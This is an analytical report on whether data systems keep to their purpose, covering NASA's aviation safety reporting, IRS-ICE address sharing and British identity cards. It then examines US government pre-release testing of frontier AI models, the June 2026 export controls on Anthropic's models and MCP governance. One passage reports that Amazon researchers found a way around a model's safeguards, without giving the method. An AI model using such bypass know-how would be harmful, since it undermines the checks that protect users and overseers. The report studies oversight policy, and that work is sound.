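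## Which laws and institutions have held a system to its purpose?

Data minimization cannot protect information that a system needs to do its job. A tax office has to know where people live, and safety investigators can't learn from a pilot's mistake without hearing about it. When somebody must hold sensitive records, laws and institutions have to prevent their use for other purposes.

### Confessing to an agency that can't punish

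In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after its pilots and an air traffic controller misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, but there was no way to pass the warning on to other airlines, according to NASA (2021). In April 1976 NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can voluntarily report errors and hazards to it.

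The FAA can suspend a pilot's license, so a pilot who reported a mistake to the FAA would be giving it evidence. Reports go instead to NASA, which has no such power. The FAA funds the reporting system and grants the legal protections, while NASA manages it and pays for its director. NASA (2016) says this arrangement is meant to ensure independence and confidentiality. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes NASA as a buffer between people who report safety lapses and those who police aviation.

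At least two analysts read each report and flag any hazard that needs an urgent warning. NASA then removes the names of people and companies, along with other identifying details, before adding the report to its database. It returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and after that it no longer has the name to disclose to anyone.

Two legal protections add to this. An FAA rule bars the agency from using the reports in enforcement, as CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* explains. The rule excludes accidents and criminal offenses, and NASA passes reports of these to the authorities with the names still on them. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, for example from a controller, a pilot who has filed a report can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. This waiver applies only if the pilot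 filed within ten days, the violation was inadvertent and didn't involve a lack of competence, and the FAA hadn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

NASA's reporting system received more than 106,000 reports in 2023 and has received over two million in all. NASA says the system has never exposed a reporter's identity. That is the agency's own account, but aviation workers would hardly keep reporting their own mistakes in such numbers if they thought it was false. After half a century, NASA still runs the system, reporting is still voluntary, and the reports are still used to improve safety.

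The aviation system's exceptions probably helped it keep its promise. From the start, it excluded crimes and accidents, the cases most likely to test that promise. Singapore's promise about contact-tracing data had no exception for serious crime, and it was broken in a murder case. The FAA also has little to gain by breaking its promise. It might win a few cases against pilots, but reports would soon stop coming in.

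### An expiry date that keeps moving

Companies that discover a cyberattack have a similar reason to keep quiet, since telling others could lead to a lawsuit or an investigation. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 authorizes them to share threat information with the government and one another, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. A company might share the address of a server that is attacking its network so that others can block it.

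Companies that follow the act's rules gain some protection from liability for sharing information. The public cannot obtain that information through freedom of information requests, and sharing it does not waive legal privilege, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (2026) explains. Regulators may not use the information to take action against a company's lawful activities, though they may use it when writing cybersecurity rules. Police, however, may use it to investigate certain other matters, including threats of death or serious injury, identity fraud and espionage.

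The act also gives federal agencies no power to demand the information or to make a grant or contract depend on it. This rules out the kind of conditional benefit that made Aadhaar hard to refuse.

The original act had a ten-year sunset clause. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November in the bill that ended a government shutdown (Morrison Foerster, *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*, 2025). That extension ran out on 30 January 2026. Four days later President Trump signed another extension, which lasted until 30 September and applied retroactively (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). A stopgap funding bill then moved the date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). The act was therefore still in force on 5 December 2026.

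Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the cyber threat-sharing law through 2035 as part of the annual defense bill, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

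The February extension changed only the act's expiry date, although a sunset clause is meant to make legislators reconsider the law itself. The clause has mostly given politicians leverage and left companies unsure whether their protection will last. This is partly because a lapse removes the protections that make it safe for companies to share information, whereas the lapse of a surveillance power takes an ability away from the government. The drafters did foresee one danger, so the limits on information shared before the expiry date continue to apply afterwards.

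Section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act is a more encouraging example. The US government used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress renewed the section several times before Edward Snowden exposed the bulk collection in 2013. When the section next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the practice. The section lapsed in 2020 when legislators could not agree on another renewal. An expiry date seems to help most when legislators have learned something since they last voted.

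### Tax records under pressure

Before 1976, the American president's administration controlled access to tax records. The Nixon White House tried to use them to harass people on its "enemies list", and after the Watergate scandal Congress made tax information confidential by default. Section 6103 of the tax code lists the exceptions, so an agency that wants a new one has to ask Congress. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), the Internal Revenue Service used to argue that each exception weakened its promise of confidentiality to people who disclosed their finances.

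One exception covers criminal investigations unrelated to tax. The head of an agency, or its inspector general, must ask in writing, give the taxpayer's name and address, cite the relevant law and explain why the information matters. Only officials "personally and directly engaged" in the case may receive it, and they may use it only for that case. Deportation is usually a civil matter, so the exception does not cover it.

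In February 2025 ICE, the immigration agency behind Secure Communities, asked the IRS for the addresses and other details of about 700,000 people with deportation orders. The IRS refused because the request did not meet legal requirements. In April the two agencies' parent departments signed an agreement on how ICE could request addresses under the criminal exception, and the acting IRS commissioner resigned in protest (Bramwell 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*).

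ICE's next request, in June, covered more than 7 million people. An ICE official wrote that the main goal was to "enrich" the agency's data with recent addresses. IRS lawyers rejected this request too, partly because ICE had not explained how the information was relevant to any criminal case.

Within a week ICE asked for the addresses of 1.28 million people. The IRS lawyer responsible for approving the request told staff to send nothing until he gave permission. Treasury officials, who oversee the IRS, told the staff to ask a different official, who approved the request the same day. On 7 August the IRS gave ICE 47,289 addresses.

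ICE had named one employee as personally and directly engaged in all 1.28 million investigations. Spending one minute on each would take more than ten years of full-time work. The IRS also failed to check that ICE already had an address for each person, which the law requires so that agencies cannot use tax records to search for people. Its procedure accepted any five or nine digits in the address field, even if they weren't a real zip code, according to Law&Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns* (2026).

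The IRS admitted in February 2026 that it had released addresses in response to incomplete requests, and estimated that this affected fewer than 5% of the people whose addresses it had disclosed. District Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly counted about 42,695 violations, 90% of the total, because she included everyone whom the IRS had matched by name and taxpayer number without comparing addresses. The IRS had counted only the cases in which that comparison would probably have failed.

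The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) describes three lawsuits, which led to the following orders.

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 | District court, Washington | Suspended the IRS procedure and barred further sharing except in strict compliance with the law |
| 5 February 2026 | District court, Massachusetts | Barred ICE and its parent department from using the data they had received |
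| 24 February 2026 | Appeals court, Washington | Refused to block the agreement itself |
| 8 September 2026 | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the November order |

The two appeals rulings can be reconciled because they addressed different questions. In February, a panel considered the text of the agreement and found that the law probably allowed ICE to obtain addresses if it met all the conditions, as Edwards (2026) wrote for the panel in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*. In September, a different panel considered what the IRS had done and found that it had probably ignored two of the conditions. When the government complained that the order hindered criminal investigations, the judges replied that this was "a gripe with Congress, not the court", as FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026) reported. They also warned that officials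 who willfully disclose tax information face civil and criminal penalties.

The First Circuit heard the government's appeal against the Massachusetts order on 7 October. The judges suggested that the government's reading of the exception could expose nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. The Massachusetts order matters because ICE was not a party to the case that Kollar-Kotelly decided, and an order that binds only the IRS can stop new disclosures but does not restrict ICE's use of the addresses it already has.

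Section 6103 worked twice, when IRS lawyers checked ICE's requests against a list of conditions and refused them. It then failed to protect 47,289 people, less than 4% of those on ICE's list. That share depended on how many entries the IRS could match with its own records, not on the law. The courts have since stopped the procedure. ICE can still get a person's current address, as Congress allowed, if it names the person, supplies an address and assigns an investigator.

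### Britain abolishes its identity cards

British National Registration was compulsory from the start. Parliament passed the *National Registration Act, 1939* on 5 September, two days after Britain declared war, and the government issued about 45 million identity cards. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against identity cards, lists the main purposes as evacuation, rationing and population statistics in *Britain's fight against ID* (2021). The register also served as an instant census because the last one was eight years old, according to Statewatch's *Identity cards in the UK*.

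The cards remained in use after the war and acquired other uses. Writers often report that they had three purposes in 1939 and 39 by 1950. The comparison is unreliable because some versions give 39 as the number of government agencies that used the records, and several agencies can share one purpose. Accounts also differ on the original three purposes, and some list conscription or national security.

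The evidence about policing is firmer. Hansard's *Identity Cards* records the health minister telling Parliament in June 1951 who could demand an identity card: uniformed police, registration and food officials, and members of the armed forces looking for deserters or escaped prisoners of war. Post Office officials could also require one under a separate regulation. By then police had standing orders to ask every driver they stopped for a card, whatever the reason.

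On 7 December 1950, Constable Harold Muckle stopped Harry Willcock in north London and asked for his identity card. Willcock refused to show it, then or later. The magistrates convicted him but imposed no punishment. On appeal, he argued that the law requiring him to show the card had lapsed when the emergency that led to it ended.

Willcock lost because the act was still in force. It had a kind of sunset clause with no date, under which it would end when the government formally declared the emergency over. According to the summary of the June 1951 judgment in *Clarence Henry Willcock v Muckle*, the government had declared the end of the war but had never issued the order that would have ended the act. Lord Goddard, the Lord Chief Justice, nevertheless criticized the police for routinely using a wartime law in peacetime, saying that this turned law-abiding people into lawbreakers.

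Egan (2014), in *Harry Willcock*, credits the case with paving the way for the abolition of the cards. The case embarrassed the government, but the cards stayed until Winston Churchill's new government, which took office in October 1951, scrapped them on 21 February 1952. Willcock's defeat may have helped to make the cards unpopular, but politicians ended the scheme and could have done so without the case.

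The abolition of the cards is a rare example of a compulsory system becoming less compulsory. But the National Health Service, which had adopted the register to keep track of its patients, went on using it for decades.

### What each safeguard needs

These cases involve five kinds of safeguard, each of which depends on something that lawmakers can check when they design a system.

| Safeguard | What it needs | How it can fail |
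|---|---|---|
| Separate custody | A holder who gains nothing from other uses and does not answer to anyone who would | Treasury officials bypassed the IRS lawyer who was holding up a request |
| Ban on other uses | Conditions specific enough for an outsider to check | The IRS procedure checked for digits instead of an address |
| Sunset clause | A fixed date, and a real review before renewal | Britain's act had no date, and Congress extended the cyber act without changing its substance |
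| Courts | Someone who knows about the misuse and has the right to sue | ICE had the addresses for 106 days before the first court order |
| Ability to leave | A tolerable alternative to taking part | Taxpayers and wartime cardholders had none |

Separate custody is the earliest safeguard, because it can stop data from reaching an agency that wants it. But keeping the data in another office achieves little if both offices have the same boss. NASA is better placed to protect data than the IRS lawyers are, because NASA is independent of the FAA and deletes the names. A court usually acts after the data has moved, so it has to rely on the recipient to obey an order not to use it.

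Courts also depend on publicity. Immigrant groups brought the *Centro* case shortly after news reports about the data-sharing plan, and Willcock could challenge the card system because a policeman had asked him for his card in person. Most of the people whose addresses the IRS disclosed probably did not know about it. A rule that officials must announce new uses in advance would make the other safeguards more effective. The November order similarly requires the IRS to notify the court before it makes further disclosures.

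The ability to leave is the only one of the five that doesn't require an official to act. If pilots stop trusting NASA, they can stop filing reports the same day, and both agencies know it. Taxpayers have no such choice, though some may stop filing returns or asking for help anyway. The Center for Taxpayer Rights, a plaintiff in the Washington case, told the court that fewer people were using its free services for low-income taxpayers. Staying away puts some pressure on the IRS, but it also harms these taxpayers, who may lose refunds or break the law.

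None of these safeguards can stop a determined legislature. Congress could amend section 6103, just as India's Parliament restored some uses of Aadhaar that the Supreme Court had struck down. But a good statute can at least make a change of purpose public. Legislators would have to amend it in public and answer for it at the next election, whereas the IRS released the addresses after a phone call from the Treasury.

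### Why famous cases can't give a rate

Researchers and journalists have little reason to write about a database that kept to its original purpose for thirty years, so a collection of well-known cases will make drift look more common than it is.

Suppose a country has 1,000 shared data systems and 100 of them drift. If writers cover half of those that drift but only 10 of the 900 that don't, readers will find 60 cases, 50 of which drifted. The rate of drift will appear to be 83% when it is actually 10%.

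Secrecy can bias the count in the other direction. While the US Treasury was secretly searching Swift's records, anyone compiling a list would have counted Swift as having kept to its purpose. Nobody knows how many similar cases are still hidden, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the published cases suggest.

Success stories are a biased sample. The Aviation Safety Reporting System is famous because it worked, and advocates of confidential reporting have good reason to cite it. It shows that a voluntary system can keep its purpose for fifty years, but not that another system with the same design probably would.

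No systematic study appears to have measured how often such systems drift. Researchers could measure this with a list made before anyone knew the outcomes, such as the public notices that US federal agencies must publish when they create a database of personal records. They could take a random sample of notices from one year and follow each database for twenty years, recording changes in purpose, compulsion and control. Comparing databases with and without a given safeguard would also help show whether it works, although lawmakers may put the strongest safeguards on the systems they consider most likely to drift.

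Until someone does this, comparisons within a single case are the most useful evidence, because the pressure and the people stay roughly the same while the safeguard changes. At the IRS, for example, lawyers refused two ICE requests within five months, and the third succeeded after Treasury officials chose a different reviewer.

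## Has voluntary government testing of AI models in the United States become a licence?

IRS lawyers could refuse ICE's requests because a published statute listed the conditions to check. No comparable statute governs the US government's testing of AI models before release, and the White House has kept its framework for the tests secret. Developers take part by agreement, and a presidential order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet in June 2026 the government caused one company to withdraw two models and persuaded another to hold back a third model.

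A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. A voluntary test can work much like one if developers feel they have to wait for officials' approval before releasing a model.

### Testing by agreement

The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISSI, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) during most of these events. Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk. They gave the government access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public information about the tests and left out other leading developers.

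On 5 May 2026 the center also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That announcement came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the center. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the underlying model could do. The agreements' stated aims were to share information, encourage voluntary improvements and help the government understand what AI could do. NIST's announcement mentioned no power to stop a release.

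The agreements were easy to expand. They allowed evaluators from across the government to take part, and the drafters had left room for rapid changes. CAISI had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives, a change that needed the companies' consent but no vote in Congress.

### The order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Officials spent weeks arguing over how restrictive and how mandatory the government's response should be. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 told agencies to design a process within 60 days that would work as follows:

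1. Agencies build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and breaks codes, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is developing is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
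4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access.

The 30 days therefore come before a limited release to partners, and the public may have to wait longer.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have by law. Under section 5, the order also gives nobody a right to enforce against the government, so a developer that felt mistreated could not sue for a breach of the order.

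The order also gave the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, although CAISI had been the industry's main point of contact. Those three bodies only had to consult the Commerce Department. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers assess the standards, while government agencies keep the final decision.

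### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organizations for defensive work. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

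Security researchers at Amazon then reported a way around some of those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed their findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). About a day later, on the afternoon of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to have a license to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

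The letter did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. The Pentagon and the NSA still had to approve Fable 5, even though other agencies had decided it could safely return, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored public access the next day.

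Anthropic gave something in return. The department dropped the license requirement after the company had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company listed four:

- It would give officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards.
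- It would quickly report serious misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It would set up teams and provide computing power for joint research with the government.
- It would work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Some of this continued earlier cooperation. But Anthropic expanded its voluntary testing as part of a settlement, while it was under a compulsory order. Bove (2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

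### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

Two White House offices that deal with cybersecurity and technology policy asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had already shown officials what the model could do, and had been working with them since before Anthropic withdrew its models. A source said the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

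OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June for about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved their participation, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that OpenAI had told officials about the partners' participation. OpenAI accepted the limit because it considered this the best route to a wide release within weeks, but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

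On 8 July, after 12 days, the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No statute or published order had required OpenAI to wait for approval.

### A finished framework with no public text

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final and that industry representatives would meet to discuss it the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

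By September a coalition from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the text of the review framework. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the big companies had read it in a preview that largely left out open-source developers, who let others download their models. If the rules favor developers that can negotiate with officials, developers who haven't seen the rules can't easily object.

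The text was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that the public did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban could prevent Britain's institute from testing American models before release, as the institute did with Fable 5.

The public may also be learning less about the tests. Days after the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

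### What a developer loses by refusing

Under earlier rules, developers could work out whether the government would be interested in a model. The previous federal threshold was 10²⁶ calculations during training, and the EU's is 10²⁵. De Mooy considers computing power a poor measure of danger, because later changes can make a model more capable without much extra computing. But a company could estimate the number of calculations before training began. The new benchmark is classified. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* points out that a company therefore has to ask officials whether a model is covered. A company that doesn't ask may find out only after launch that officials consider its model dangerous.

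A developer that refuses early access saves up to 30 days but gives up the chance to fix a problem quietly. If officials find a flaw only after release, the developer may have to withdraw a product that customers already depend on, instead of delaying the launch. The 30 days are not a firm limit, however. De Mooy notes that nobody has said publicly when the period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when it runs out.

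Only participants benefit from the choice of trusted partners. Reddy argues that this makes taking part a competitive asset, because the government helps decide who gets the newest models first. De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organizations had access by August and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. The order does not stop a developer from choosing its own early customers, so the pressure to take part depends on how much those customers value official approval. Developers that pass the review could advertise it, and buyers might then start to distrust any that stay silent.

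The government's older powers add a further risk. Suppose a developer would lose 20 times as much by withdrawing a model after launch as by waiting for a review. Refusing the review is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a forced withdrawal by less than five percentage points. After June, every developer knew that a forced withdrawal was possible, so officials could pressure a company without threatening it.

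But fear of an order is a reason to join the tests only if companies that take part are less likely to receive one than companies that refuse. Anthropic had given the government access before launch and still had to withdraw its models. Fear of an order is a better reason to agree to a specific request from officials, as OpenAI did two weeks later.

A developer could still decline and bet that the government would not escalate. Reddy thinks this unlikely after the June order. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the review would have gaps if major developers refused to take part. A developer that can be confident its models are well below the benchmark should lose little by refusing.

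### Three readings of the June order

In the Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner argues that a series of steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Officials set the standards, choose who gets early access and decide when a company may release its model. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to secret, unlimited discretion. A president could, for example, give one party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other. Nobody has reported anything like that, so the argument is about what the system permits.

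Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds it plausible that export-control law gave the Commerce Department the authority for the order. The law covers technology as well as goods, and it treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The department can impose a license requirement at once by writing to a company, without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

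How far the power reaches is less clear. Fable 5 stays on Anthropic's servers, and users send it requests and get answers back. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to it. Rozenshtein notes that the government might instead treat dangerous answers as the export. It would then have to explain why it banned all foreign use, and that explanation would depend on how well Anthropic's safeguards worked. Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless". One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorized the order. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later.

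David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's account, which Rozenshtein summarizes. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that Fable's safeguards could fail in a way he likened to making a cyber weapon work. Officials then asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. By his account, Anthropic refused, putting its consumer product ahead of safety, and the government turned to export controls as a last resort.

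Anthropic agrees that the researchers found a flaw but disputes how serious it was. The company says the flaw exposed only routine defensive work, and that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the most worrying result in the report. It also says CAISI researchers who tested its old and new safeguards agreed that they were extremely strong. This would be good evidence if outsiders could check it, but they can't, and Anthropic published it while trying to restore its reputation. The government had published even less. In late July, Rasser wrote that the technical details were still unclear, and that it was also unclear whether any third party had confirmed them.

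Some observers suspected the government of retaliating against Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026 after the company sought limits on the military's use of its models. In mid-June the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on models with comparable abilities. But less than two weeks later officials also restricted OpenAI, with which they were on better terms, so retaliation is a less convincing explanation for the whole policy. It is still unclear why OpenAI got a request while Anthropic got an order. One possible reason is that Fable 5 was already on sale and Anthropic had, by Sacks's account, already refused a request.

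Rasser argues that the dispute over motives matters less than the procedure. A competitor's private report to a cabinet member led to a worldwide shutdown, with no independent check and no public explanation. Even if the technical concern was sound, the government had no established way to respond proportionately, such as requiring a repair and closer monitoring while the model stayed available.

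### A disputed request to pause research

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about weaknesses in cryptography that it might not have found by itself. Researchers at the two companies had separately discovered these mathematical weaknesses, in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had "disclosed discoveries" affecting cryptography in current use, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

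The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both companies some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. A small team was to do any further work in close coordination with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption.

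The companies' joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), mentions neither a pause nor a request for one. The companies say they consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when", restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They also argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. On 8 December the NSA pushed back on the reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

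The existence of the request is therefore disputed, but the companies' disclosures and the limits on publication that followed are not. Both could be ordinary good practice, since researchers who find a dangerous flaw often give defenders time to fix it before revealing the details.

### Did the companies' own information supply the grounds?

If voluntary testing has drifted into licensing, we would expect to find the government using information that companies shared for one purpose to control something else. The three episodes differ in this respect.

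| Government action | Where its information came from | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon's report on Fable 5 | Compulsory order |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's previews for officials | Request |
| Pause in cryptography research (disputed) | The companies' reports of their discoveries | Request, if there was one |

The order against Anthropic fits the drift claim poorly. The finding came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, and reached the government through a conversation between a chief executive and a cabinet secretary. No public account suggests that the government's own pre-launch tests produced it. The legal power for the order probably came from a 2018 export-control law. Executive Order 14409 was ten days old at the time, and agencies did not finish its framework until August.

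The order would therefore probably have come without the framework. Months of briefings about Mythos may have made officials quicker to see Amazon's report as an emergency, but no public evidence shows how much difference this made. The order's influence on the framework is clearer, because Anthropic offered the government more access to its future models while trying to get the controls lifted. An older power thus strengthened the voluntary system. In 2001, American customs officials similarly used their existing authority over passenger inspections to penalize airlines that had not joined a voluntary data scheme.

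GPT-5.6 is a better example of drift. OpenAI showed officials the model before its launch, and in response they asked the company to limit the launch. If OpenAI had shown them nothing, they would have had less reason and less time to ask. The unfinished framework also contributed, since OpenAI described the limit as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on the framework and on a repeatable process for later releases. CAISI's agreements had been meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements". Officials were now using what they learned from a developer to decide who could have its product, although OpenAI did not say whether they had learned it through its CAISI agreement.

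If the NSA did ask for a pause, the cryptography case shows the most direct link between disclosure and control. Companies may also test less or report later if they expect the agency receiving their discoveries to want the research stopped. American pilots, by contrast, report their mistakes to NASA partly because NASA cannot punish them. The government has good reasons to want companies' reports quickly, so it would lose something if they became rarer.

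### The position in December 2026

Testing was still legally voluntary, but in practice the government seemed to be deciding on releases more often than the public knew. VandeHei reported on 6 December that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA sometimes slowed unreleased ones. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but does not name the models or say which legal power, if any, officials used. He calls the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking" and argues that only the NSA has the staff and skills to test the strongest models.

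For the few companies with the most capable models, voluntary testing looks like a licence in practice. The public evidence is limited to one order, one request followed by a clearance, and reports based mainly on unnamed sources. A better test would come if a leading developer released a covered model without a review, or against officials' wishes. If the government then did nothing, the review would be optional. No such case has been reported.

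On the scale used for the earlier government schemes, the change in purpose scores 2, because officials went from measuring models to influencing their release. Compulsion scores 1, since nobody has shown that a company was punished for refusing a test. Control also scores 1. The government ran the tests from the start, but the main decisions moved to an intelligence agency from a civilian center that had published some of its results.

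A formal license could give developers more protection than they have now. De Mooy asks for a public description of which models are covered, a time limit after which developers may proceed, and criteria for choosing trusted partners. Developers would also get written reasons and a right to appeal, and the public would get yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed and the results. De Mooy notes that companies in regulated industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals already have basic rights to notice and appeal. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute, and some members of Congress have introduced bills to create such a process.

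## Could agent protocols and identity systems decide who may use AI agents?

Even when a developer is free to release a model, the model depends on other people's systems to work as an agent. It needs tools that can process its requests and websites that allow it access. Agent protocols set how agents communicate with tools, and identity systems increasingly affect which agents can use websites. A company or government that controlled either could in effect decide whose agents work, even where the law lets anyone run one.

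### A common format for tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, provides a common format for connecting AI agents to tools such as calendars, databases and email services. If every pair needed its own connection, developers would have to write 50,000 of them to link 50 agents to 1,000 tools, but with MCP they need only one for each agent and one for each tool, or 1,050 in all. Whoever offers a tool runs a small program called a server. The agent's software sends the server a request in the standard format, and the server carries it out and returns the result.

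OpenAI began supporting MCP across its products in March 2025. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) reports more than 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026, about 15 months after the protocol's release. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. This comparison makes MCP's growth look more impressive than it was, because publishing a small program on an existing network is much easier than connecting a computer to a new one. But it does show how little time people had to debate the protocol before they depended on it.

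Using MCP is voluntary, but it spread through network effects, and developers who depart from its specification must accept that some tools will stop working with their agents. Whoever writes the specification therefore has power over people who never agreed to obey it. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) lists some of what the specification decides: what counts as a tool, which data may flow under what authorization, and how agents treat personal data.

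### Who writes the specification

In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up under the Linux Foundation with OpenAI, Google and other companies. The donation left the project's leadership in place, although it formally moved control from one company to many. Two lead maintainers, appointed for life, hold "ultimate authority over MCP's direction and governance". Below them, six core maintainers make the technical decisions. Since the donation, the project has adopted a rule that only the lead maintainers may propose changes to how it is governed.

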